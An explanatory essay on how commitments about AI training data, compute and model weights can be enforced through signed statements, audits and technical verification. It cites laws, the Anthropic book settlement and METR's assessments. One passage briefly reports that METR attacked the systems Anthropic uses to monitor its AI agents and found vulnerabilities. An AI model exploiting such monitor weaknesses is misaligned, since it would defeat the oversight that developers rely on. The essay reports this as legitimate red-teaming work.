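# Signed Statements, Inspections and Technical Verification as Ways to Enforce AI Commitments

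## What is promised, and three ways to check it

Companies that build AI systems, companies that buy AI chips and the governments that regulate both make promises about how AI is developed and used. For example, a developer assures a publisher that it left the publisher's books out of its new model's training data. The owner of a large computing cluster agrees with a regulator not to use it for any training run above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A contractor whose licence has run out confirms that it has deleted a developer's model from its servers and kept no copy. The other party cannot tell from outside whether the promise has been kept, and breaking it may bring a lot of money or, between states, a military lead.

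One way to enforce such a promise is an *attestation*, a signed statement by the party bound by the promise that it has kept it, usually with a penalty for lying. A second is to send outsiders to check. In an *audit*, an outside body examines records, systems and staff against a stated standard. In an *inspection*, outside people visit premises or look directly at equipment or data. The third is *technical verification*, which checks the claim with cryptographic, statistical or physical tests that do not rely on the word of the party being checked. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, sorts the options a little differently, into human-led audits, software mechanisms, hardware mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers. The board accepts self-reporting as a starting point but holds that it does not replace outside oversight.

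Engineers also use "attestation" to mean a report on a chip's identity or software, signed with a key stored in the chip. This is called *hardware attestation*. A court can punish the person behind a human attestation, but a hardware attestation relies only on the chip being difficult to tamper with. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes that security engineers generally expect an owner with unlimited physical access to the chip to tamper with it successfully.

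### Data, computing and weights

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. To train the model, the developer runs examples from the *training data* through it, measures the error in the output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. For a language model, the data are mostly text, much of it from the web. After training, the model runs without the data, and nobody can tell which books it was trained on simply by reading the weights.

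*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Developers train models on *AI chips*, specialised processors that they link together by the thousand. Nvidia's H100, a chip often used for comparison, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy a little over 300 H100s for a year, or 10,000 of them for twelve days. These figures assume full speed, which real runs never reach. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals for international agreements with a hard ceiling on training compute. The proposed ceilings differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

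Chips are much easier to track than data or weights. They are physical, they draw power, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Anyone with access to a dataset or a set of weights can copy it without changing the original. Shavit concedes that once somebody has trained a model in breach of a rule, others can copy its weights undetectably. The cluster owner's promise therefore concerns objects that an inspector can count, while the contractor's promise concerns the absence of a file that would fit on a drive in a desk.

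### Declared and undeclared uses

The clearest map of what a verifier has to establish comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who also propose six layers of checks to do it. From computer security they take the terms *prover*, for the party that must show it kept its promise, and *verifier*, for the party that checks. The prover first declares what computing it owns and what it did with it. Their scheme covers large-scale work only, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months. The verifier then has four things to find out:

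1. Did the prover really do the computing it reported, in the way it reported?
2. If the report is accurate, did the work comply with the rules?
3. Does the report account for all the computing at known sites?
4. Are there sites that the prover never reported?

The cluster owner could break its commitment in several ways. It might report a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations that actually used three times as many. It might report everything truthfully and hope that nobody notices a breach; Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer who openly lists training data that contains forbidden biological sequences. It might leave a second job on the same cluster out of the report. Or it might do the forbidden run in a building that the regulator does not know about.

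Omissions are harder to catch than false reports. A verifier can test a false report because it specifies the data, the program and the resulting weights. To rule out an omission, the verifier has no such claim to test and must show that something did not happen.

This can be done at known sites, because the number of chips limits the total amount of computing. The verifier counts the chips, works out how much computing they could have done in the period, subtracts the declared uses and asks about the difference. This is called *compute accounting*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a version in which AI companies log every job with the GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and publish the totals by purpose. They acknowledge that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could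 hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, then at a company with 100,000 chips of H100 speed the error equals the output of 6,000 chips, enough in principle for a run of 10²⁵ operations in under three weeks. Compute accounting this precise could show that a company had moved most of its chips from research to serving customers, but could not rule out a single forbidden run at the 10²⁵ limit.

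Hidden sites have no such ceiling, because the verifier does not know what to count. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The research organisation Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the buildings that house about 15% of them. More could be located, since Epoch looked only for large facilities and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would trace many of the rest and leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

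Larger data centres are easier to find. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips (10,000 H100-equivalents) draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of rooftop cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is actively hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they admit that their 10,000 figure is based on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

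How much this matters depends on the limit. A supermarket-sized site with 1,000 H100s could in principle finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about four months. The same site would need more than thirty years for a run of 10²⁷, and finishing that run in four months would take 100,000 chips, which are much harder to hide. Over time, better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing, so a limit meant to cover that capability has to come down, which brings it closer to what a small site can do.

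Researchers have given hidden sites less attention than the other problems. Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus on watching chips already under control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is typical. It describes how to record a fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the prover can later show that its declared work matches the record, but it leaves undeclared sites out of scope. Exceptions include *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), which examines whether heat, sound or pictures would reveal a cluster on the seabed.

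The neglect matters because a cheater chooses where to cheat. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system of checks is about as good as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch 95% of false reports but only 10% of hidden sites, a rational prover builds a hidden site, and the system's real detection rate is near 10%. But they note that hiding a site may cost so much that the prover prefers to file a false report, despite the higher risk of being caught, and that a prover may also spread a violation over several places.

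### The prover who cheats only if unseen

Verifiers do not need to catch everything. Cryptographers used to design for two sorts of opponent: a "semi-honest" one, who follows the procedure but snoops, and a "malicious" one, who will do anything. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added one in between, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this fairly described business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure brings embarrassment and lost reputation. Shavit applied the idea to AI training, where a *covert cheater* is a prover willing to break the promise only if it expects not to be caught.

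A decent chance of exposure can be enough against an opponent like that, and it takes far less work than certainty. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens all but one to check for cheating. This catches a cheat at least half the time with three copies, and about nine times in ten with ten copies.

How large the chance must be depends on the stakes. Say that cheating brings a gain G, that the verifier detects it with probability p, and that detection costs the cheater a loss L, which takes in fines, cancelled contracts and bad press. A cheater who keeps the gain either way expects to come out with G − p × L. Cheating stops paying when

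p × L > G

that is, when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. For a gain of $100 million and an even chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. If the chance is only 5%, it has to exceed $2 billion.

A cheater who must give back the gain if caught is easier to deter, and the condition softens to p × L > (1 − p) × G. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about bank robbers, who are harder to deter if they can keep the money. With AI, the stricter condition, in which the cheater keeps the gain, is often the realistic one. A regulator can fine a company for a forbidden training run, but the staff still know what they learned from it, and a copy of the weights may survive. Deterrence also depends on the cheater's own estimate of p, so even a strong check deters only if cheaters know about it, and a weak one can work for a while if everyone believes in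 it.

A recent pact is an example of a commitment with a small L. In late September 2026, six companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The plan centres on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It fills one page and specifies no consequence for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Even if the audits were perfect and p were 1, the pact would deter only breaches that gain a company less than it would lose from bad publicity.

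Attestations backed by penalties mainly raise L, because a company that signs a false statement can face a punishment that a quiet breach would not bring. They do little to raise p unless someone inside the company talks. Audits, inspections and technical tests do raise p, and the size of the increase can be partly calculated.

### What random checks can catch

Verifiers can seldom look at everything, so they pick items at random: chips, steps of a training run, documents in a dataset. Suppose that a fraction f of the items is false, and that a check of a false item shows it to be false with probability r, the *recognition rate*. A single random check catches something only if it lands on a false item and the test then works, which has probability f × r. It comes up empty with probability 1 − f·r. If the checks are independent, all n of them come up empty with probability (1 − f·r)ⁿ, so the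 chance of catching at least one false item is

1 − (1 − f·r)ⁿ

With 1% of the items false, 300 checks and a test that never misses, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the pool hardly matters. Three hundred checks do as well on a million items as on a hundred thousand, provided the false share is the same. (In a small pool they do slightly better, because the verifier does not draw the same item twice.)

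Other fields have long used this arithmetic. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sizes its samples to reach a chosen probability of detecting a falsified report on nuclear material. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) splits that probability into the same two parts, the chance of selecting a defective item and the chance that the measurement then identifies it. Plant inspectors at borders commonly aim for 95% confidence. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) warns against assuming that an inspector who handles an infested plant will always notice the pest, and gives 80% as an example of a lower detection rate.

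A rate of 80% does little harm. Much lower rates ruin the method, as the formula shows for a pool in which 1% of the items are false:

| Recognition rate r | Chance of a catch with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.8 | 91% | about 370 |
| 0.1 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

Even the lower rows overstate the chance of catching a covert cheater. The formula assumes that each check is an independent chance of detection, which is reasonable when a tired inspector misses a beetle. But a covert cheater designs the false item to pass the verifier's particular test, and an item that passes once will probably pass every time. An inspector who counts server cases will count dummy servers as real ones, whether there are thirty or three thousand. Money spent on a larger sample is then wasted, and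 the verifier needs a different test.

Shavit's plan for checking AI chips shows what a high recognition rate requires. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days. A chip used in a forbidden run for a month would have about a 95% chance of holding at least one fingerprint from it, so r would be about 0.95. Inspectors would then need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations among 100,000 chips. The plan works only if the prover cannot switch off the logging or fake the fingerprints without leaving evidence.

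Random checks can also miss very small violations. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese and colleagues derived the same formula, for a perfect test, to check whether a storage company still holds a customer's file. They found random checks efficient when the company has damaged 1% of the blocks, but unsatisfactory when it has damaged only one block. The publisher's books may well be a few documents among many millions. Baker and colleagues described a similar limit to their own scheme. It covers a rule on 90% of a model's training data, but may not cover a rule on all of the data, such as "none of your books", because a developer could break that rule with very little computing.

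A random check also cannot find chips outside the pool it samples. If the cluster owner lists 10,000 chips and keeps 2,000 more in a warehouse across the border, the verifier draws only from the 10,000. If those are all clean, f is zero, and so is the chance of detecting a violation, however many chips the inspectors open and however good their test is. Unless the warehouse is discovered some other way, p × L is also zero, whatever the size of the fine.

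## The case for signed statements backed by penalties

A signed statement can cover chips in a warehouse across the border even if the regulator doesn't know where to look. If a cluster owner signs "we control 10,000 AI chips and no others" while hiding another 2,000 there, the statement is false, and an electricity bill or one talkative employee can prove it.

Attestation also requires no new chips or cryptography, so a company can sign a statement this week, and it doesn't have to show outsiders its weights, data or customer list. Signed statements can also cover intentions, which no instrument can measure. A chip's log may show that a training run took place, but not whether managers meant to follow their own safety policy or whether they plan to train on customers' data next year. In English and American law, a promise made with no intention of keeping it can amount to fraud.

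Signed statements also make a breach much easier to explain to a judge. A company caught with forbidden data can plead a misunderstanding or blame a careless engineer if nobody signed anything, but if somebody did, the same data show that they signed a false statement.

### From promise to penalty

A contractor's certificate that it has deleted a developer's model is worth little unless the wording is specific enough to be proven false. A single backup tape holding the weights would disprove "No copy of the weights exists on any device we own or rent," but almost no discovery would disprove "We have taken appropriate steps to remove the model."

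Requiring a named person to sign means that a much smaller penalty can deter cheating, because the company gets most of the gain while the individual faces the criminal penalty. At the same 5% chance of detection that called for a $2 billion penalty on the company, a manager who would gain a $500,000 bonus should refuse to sign a false statement once the personal loss from being caught exceeds $10 million. Many people would consider a prison sentence worse than that. Under the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, for example, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report risks up to 20 years in prison.

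A company could respond by choosing a signatory who knows nothing, since an ignorant person can sign a false statement without lying. A serious attestation therefore includes a duty to inquire, which requires the signatory to question the engineers, read the logs and list what they did to find out. A duty to keep records also helps. If the contractor must keep its storage logs for five years and the logs are gone, the developer can prove that breach without finding the missing copy.

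Then the lie has to come out, through a lawsuit, a whistleblower or a leak. How often this happens with AI promises is anyone's guess, but the number of people in on the secret clearly matters. Suppose that n people know, and that each has a chance q of revealing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that it comes out within T years is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵀ

With q at 1%, a secret shared by 20 engineers has about a 63% chance of surfacing within five years. For a copy of the weights kept by one administrator, the chance is about 5%. The first figure is probably too high, because colleagues share loyalties, lawyers and stock options, so their decisions to speak up aren't independent. Still, a signed statement should protect better against a secret training run, which takes a team, than against a secret copy.

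### Laws that rely on what developers state

Several recent AI laws depend on this mechanism, or on parts of it.

| Rule | Who makes the statement | What it covers | Who may check | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The model's provider | Summary of training content, technical documentation and, for the most capable models, safety measures | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and access to the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
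| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Plans for managing catastrophic risk, reports on new models, serious incidents | The state's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Summary of the training data, including its sources and any copyrighted material | The law names nobody | The law sets no fine; the state's unfair-competition law allows $2,500 per violation |
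| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety plans and serious incidents | The state's Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU has the heaviest penalty. Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers an accepted way to meet the Act's duties on transparency, copyright and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, including for misleading answers to its questions, and a company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million. But the public summary of training content is coarse. The Commission's template asks for the main datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume, so a developer could fill it in honestly without mentioning the publisher's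 books. Under the Act's preamble, the AI Office does not check training data work by work.

SB 53 comes closest to punishing a lie itself. When Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, California became the first state with a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The maximum penalty of $1 million applies whether a large developer publishes nothing, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own published plan, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Lawmakers weakened the bill before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The August 2025 version in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) still required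 independent third-party audits, which the final law does not.

For a company at the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is about eighteen hours of revenue. Fines for several violations would add up, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists lost public goodwill as a further consequence, but the fine alone will not stop a breach worth tens of millions. The law also doesn't require any individual to certify anything. A draft of SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have expanded the crime of perjury, according to the California Legislature's digest. The good-faith exemption leaves the courts to decide how much a company must ask its own staff before a statement counts as reasonable.

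Under California's *SB 53*, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so journalists and rival researchers cannot compare them with what the company says elsewhere. Employees can make that comparison, and the law protects those who report to the authorities.

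New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the federal government could still override both it and California's. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot override a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### How companies score on their own promises

Governments have more experience with promises that carry no penalty. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that most of them made in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as "insider threat detection program", and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at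 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average score for that commitment was 17% (the results section gives 22.9%, which does not fit the individual scores listed there).

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so they don't show that companies kept about half their promises. As Wang and colleagues point out, the signatories had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and a company may guard its weights well and have good reasons for not disclosing how. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking images and audio, many because they don't generate either. A company also kept its point for a constructive step even if its other conduct contradicted it.

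The scorers' disagreements matter more for attestation. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on 117, almost a quarter. They blamed this partly on uneven documentation and partly on vague wording in the commitments, such as "empowering trust and safety teams". If two careful readers cannot agree on whether a company kept its promise, a prosecutor is unlikely to be able to prove that the company lied about it.

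Asking the companies directly does not solve this. In an earlier review that Wang and colleagues discuss, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, so the evidence of their compliance was more statements from the companies themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies publish a report on their actions, for example six months after signing.

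### Two statements in the Anthropic settlement

A private lawsuit has produced more exact wording. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company Anthropic for downloading pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) also requires it to destroy the files it downloaded from both collections, and every copy that originates from them, within 30 days of final judgment, and to certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. Anthropic may keep copies it scanned.

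The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that the court entered final judgment on 20 July 2026, so the 30 days ran out on 19 August. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), which the authors' lawyers filed two weeks later, accounts for the money almost to the cent but does not mention the certificate. This omission proves little, because the certificate goes to the lawyers and the agreement does not require anyone to file it in court. But other publishers and the public cannot tell from the report whether the files are gone.

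Anthropic may have to keep the files it promised to destroy, because the agreement excuses any destruction that would conflict with a legal duty to preserve evidence. Authors who opted out of the settlement are suing the company separately, partly over its downloads, and it was still fighting over evidence in those suits in October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026). If a preservation duty covers the files, Anthropic could honestly certify that it had destroyed very little.

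The destruction clause also does not specify who signs, whether they sign under oath, or how thoroughly the company must search for copies. It gives the authors no right to check for themselves. If they learn of a surviving copy, they can return to the court, which kept the power to enforce the agreement.

In the second statement, Anthropic represents that no part of the two datasets was in the training corpus of any of its "commercially released" language models. This wording excludes models that the company trained but never sold. The gap is real, since PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026) describes a court filing in which the company says it stopped a run to remove LibGen and PiLiMi books. The word "datasets" also narrows the statement, which would still be true if Anthropic had trained on a scan of a paper copy of a book that was also in LibGen.

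Some authors objected to the settlement and asked for more, including the deletion of AI models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) held that these requests went beyond the scope of the settlement, and pointed instead to the destruction duty and to Anthropic's statement about training.

If the training statement were false, another lawsuit might well expose it. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic, and PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026) reports that the publishers won access to the contents of both datasets in September 2025. An opponent who had both the pirated files and court-ordered access to the training data could compare the two. Destroying the pirated files makes that comparison harder for whoever sues next. Recording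 the files' fingerprints before destroying them would have kept the comparison possible without keeping the books.

### Rewriting "we did not train on X"

Suppose that the publisher from the first example has 4,000 books, and that the developer offers to sign "we did not train on your books". The publisher's lawyer could ask for this instead:

> 1. On 1 December 2026 the Company states that the data used to train every model it has trained since 1 January 2021 contained no passage of more than 500 words from the 4,000 books in Schedule A. This statement covers passages obtained from any source, all stages of training, and models the Company did not release.
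> 2. The chief technology officer signs this statement after making the inquiries in Schedule B.
> 3. The Company has lodged with an independent agent a hash of the training data and of the final weights of each model.
> 4. The Company will keep the data, weights, training logs and purchase records for seven years.
> 5. Once a year, an auditor acceptable to both sides may search all the training data for the books and compare the data with the hashes.
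> 6. If the statement is false, or the Company cannot produce the records, it will pay $30,000 for each affected book and withdraw the affected models until it has retrained them without the books.

The dates settle which models the statement covers, so the developer cannot later excuse a false statement as a change of plan. "Any source" and "whether or not it released the model" close the gaps in the Anthropic wording. The 500-word limit is for the developer's sake, because reviews and fan sites across the web quote from books, and an honest company could never sign a statement that its data contained no sentence from any of the 4,000. A company asked to sign an impossible clause will either refuse or sign without checking, and neither helps the publisher.

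A hash, in the third term, is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Once the developer has lodged the hash (a *hash commitment*), it cannot secretly delete the books from its archive before the auditor arrives, because the altered archive would no longer match. The hash does not prove that the developer trained the model on that archive. A developer could lodge the hash of a dataset without the books and train on one that includes them. Detecting this requires a technical test that ties the data to the model's weights.

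Keeping records is a small burden for an honest developer. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, already advises developers to keep detailed records of where their data came from and to be ready to certify destruction formally. The publisher benefits greatly because the sixth term treats missing records as a breach, so a developer that destroys the evidence owes the same penalty as if it had been found.

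The audit right raises the chance of detection the most. It has to cover all the data, because 300 random checks in a training set of 400 million documents would have a 0.3% chance of finding one of the 4,000 books. A computer can search the whole set for known passages, though a cheater who paraphrased the books first would defeat a simple search.

The last part of the contract is the remedy. At $30,000 a book, about ten times the payment per book in the Anthropic settlement, the developer would owe $120 million if it had used all 4,000 books. With a 50% chance of detection, that deters a breach worth up to $60 million. The duty to withdraw and retrain adds to the deterrence by taking back part of the gain. But American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum far out of proportion to the likely harm. This limits the penalty a contract can set, and anything larger has to come from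 statute or criminal law.

### Hidden lies and unreachable signatories

A better clause does not help if the lie is never discovered. The contractor's administrator can sign that every copy is gone while keeping one on a drive in the desk, and no term about dates or hashes will reveal it. Facebook accepted certificates of deletion in the Cambridge Analytica affair and learned how unreliable they can be. An audit right does not reach data that the developer has left out of its records either.

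Whoever signs must also be within reach of a court. A chip buyer can use a company with a rented address and no staff to sign a declaration about who will use the chips, then dissolve the company. By the time anyone discovers the declaration was false, there may be nobody left to sue. Asking for a parent company's guarantee or a deposit held by a third party partly solves this problem, but makes attestation slower and more expensive.

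Raising a penalty also adds no deterrence once it exceeds what a company can pay. The theoretical damages in the *Bartz* case were more than $70 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* notes that a loss at trial could have bankrupted Anthropic. A company with $2 billion in assets loses the same $2 billion whether it owes $3 billion or $70 billion. A start-up that will fail anyway without a better model has even less to fear.

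Critics of the settlement worried about the opposite problem. The Conference Board's *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case* reports their complaint that $1.5 billion was less than 1% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation at the time and might not deter anyone. Valuation is the wrong measure, though, because deterrence depends on how much the company gained from the pirated books, which might be far more or far less than $1.5 billion, and on how likely it thought a lawsuit was when it downloaded them.

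Between states, legal penalties may not reach even a rich and easily identified signatory. If a government falsely declares to a rival that it has stopped a training run, no court is likely to fine the government or jail the minister who signed. The rival can impose sanctions or leave the agreement, but it first needs evidence it trusts, and the signed declaration does not provide any.

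## The case for audits and inspections

Outside auditors and inspectors can gather that evidence themselves on site, and they can change their questions as they learn. Suppose an auditor visits the cluster owner to check its list of training runs and finds that the December electricity bill is too high for the runs listed. She asks the shift engineer, who mentions a customer's job that ran over the holidays, but when she asks for that customer's contract, there isn't one. Someone designing a test in advance would probably not have thought to look for an invented customer.

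People with access can also find out whether a safeguard works, which documents rarely show. Wang and colleagues, working from public documents, couldn't tell which companies guarded their model weights well. An outsider with access can test a safeguard by attacking it. A staff member at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in March 2026 that the exercise had turned up several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, turned up more.

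Audits can also start before anyone has built new instruments. Many of the technical tests for AI chips are still research projects, and Baker and colleagues expect provers to be able to get around them until the research progresses substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so they could be ready much sooner.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They have some interest in the outcome, since the lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and several others work at organisations that evaluate models, such as METR.

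Under their plan, auditors check a company's safety and security claims and measure its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended model behaviour, theft of weights or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction. These risks do not include a broken promise to a publisher about its books, though much of the same access would help auditors check such a promise.

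The auditors look at the whole company because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees the product. They therefore need to see the model's internals, the training process, how the company allocates its computing power, and the records of who decided what. They also need to interview staff.

How much an audit proves depends on how much access the auditors get. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from a review lasting a fixed time at the lowest level to continuous checking at the highest.

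| Level | What the auditors examine | What a reader still takes on trust | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one AI system, for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | That the company's information is accurate and complete | Frontier AI in general, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company says | The companies closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
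| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions again | Nobody yet, because it isn't feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | Very little, because auditors can rule out material deception | Nobody yet, because it isn't feasible |

AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows how much an audit at this level can leave to trust, because it relied partly on an attestation from OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

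Brundage and colleagues call the top level, AAL-4, "deception-resilient". At a lower level, an auditor who receives a training log checks whether the company followed the rules according to that log. At AAL-4 the auditor also has to establish that the log is genuine, that it includes every job, and that the tested model is the one customers use. These extra checks will seldom change the conclusion about a company that makes honest mistakes, but they matter when a company is cheating covertly, because it will hand over a clean log and keep the real one. The word "material" allows for small lies that wouldn't alter the auditor's conclusion.

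Interviews alone cannot establish everything AAL-4 requires if the company prepares well for them. AAL-4 would need tests that work even if the company lies, so it depends on technical verification as much as on auditors.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, contains a promise that outsiders cannot check from published material. The policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), to meet this threshold the company must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research work rather than from more computing or other inputs. Most of the figures needed to judge this are inside the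 company.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine the pace of its AI research and development, and METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to those models, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

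Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The main evidence they could publish is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

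Being there helped METR in ways a questionnaire would not have. METR learned when new models became available to most employees, so it could put models that never went on sale on the same timeline as the public ones. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. A company could have accurately reported that poll result in a signed statement, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. One researcher said people now tried ideas they used to skip because each had taken a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

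METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that calling it roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

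The public sentence matched the company's central estimate, so a prosecutor would have had little basis for a case. Only someone who had read both versions could point out that it left the wrong impression. An audit can also fault the reasoning behind a claim. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

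Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, read the published version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had written earlier that month that it might do so imminently, so it is hard to know how much the audit contributed.

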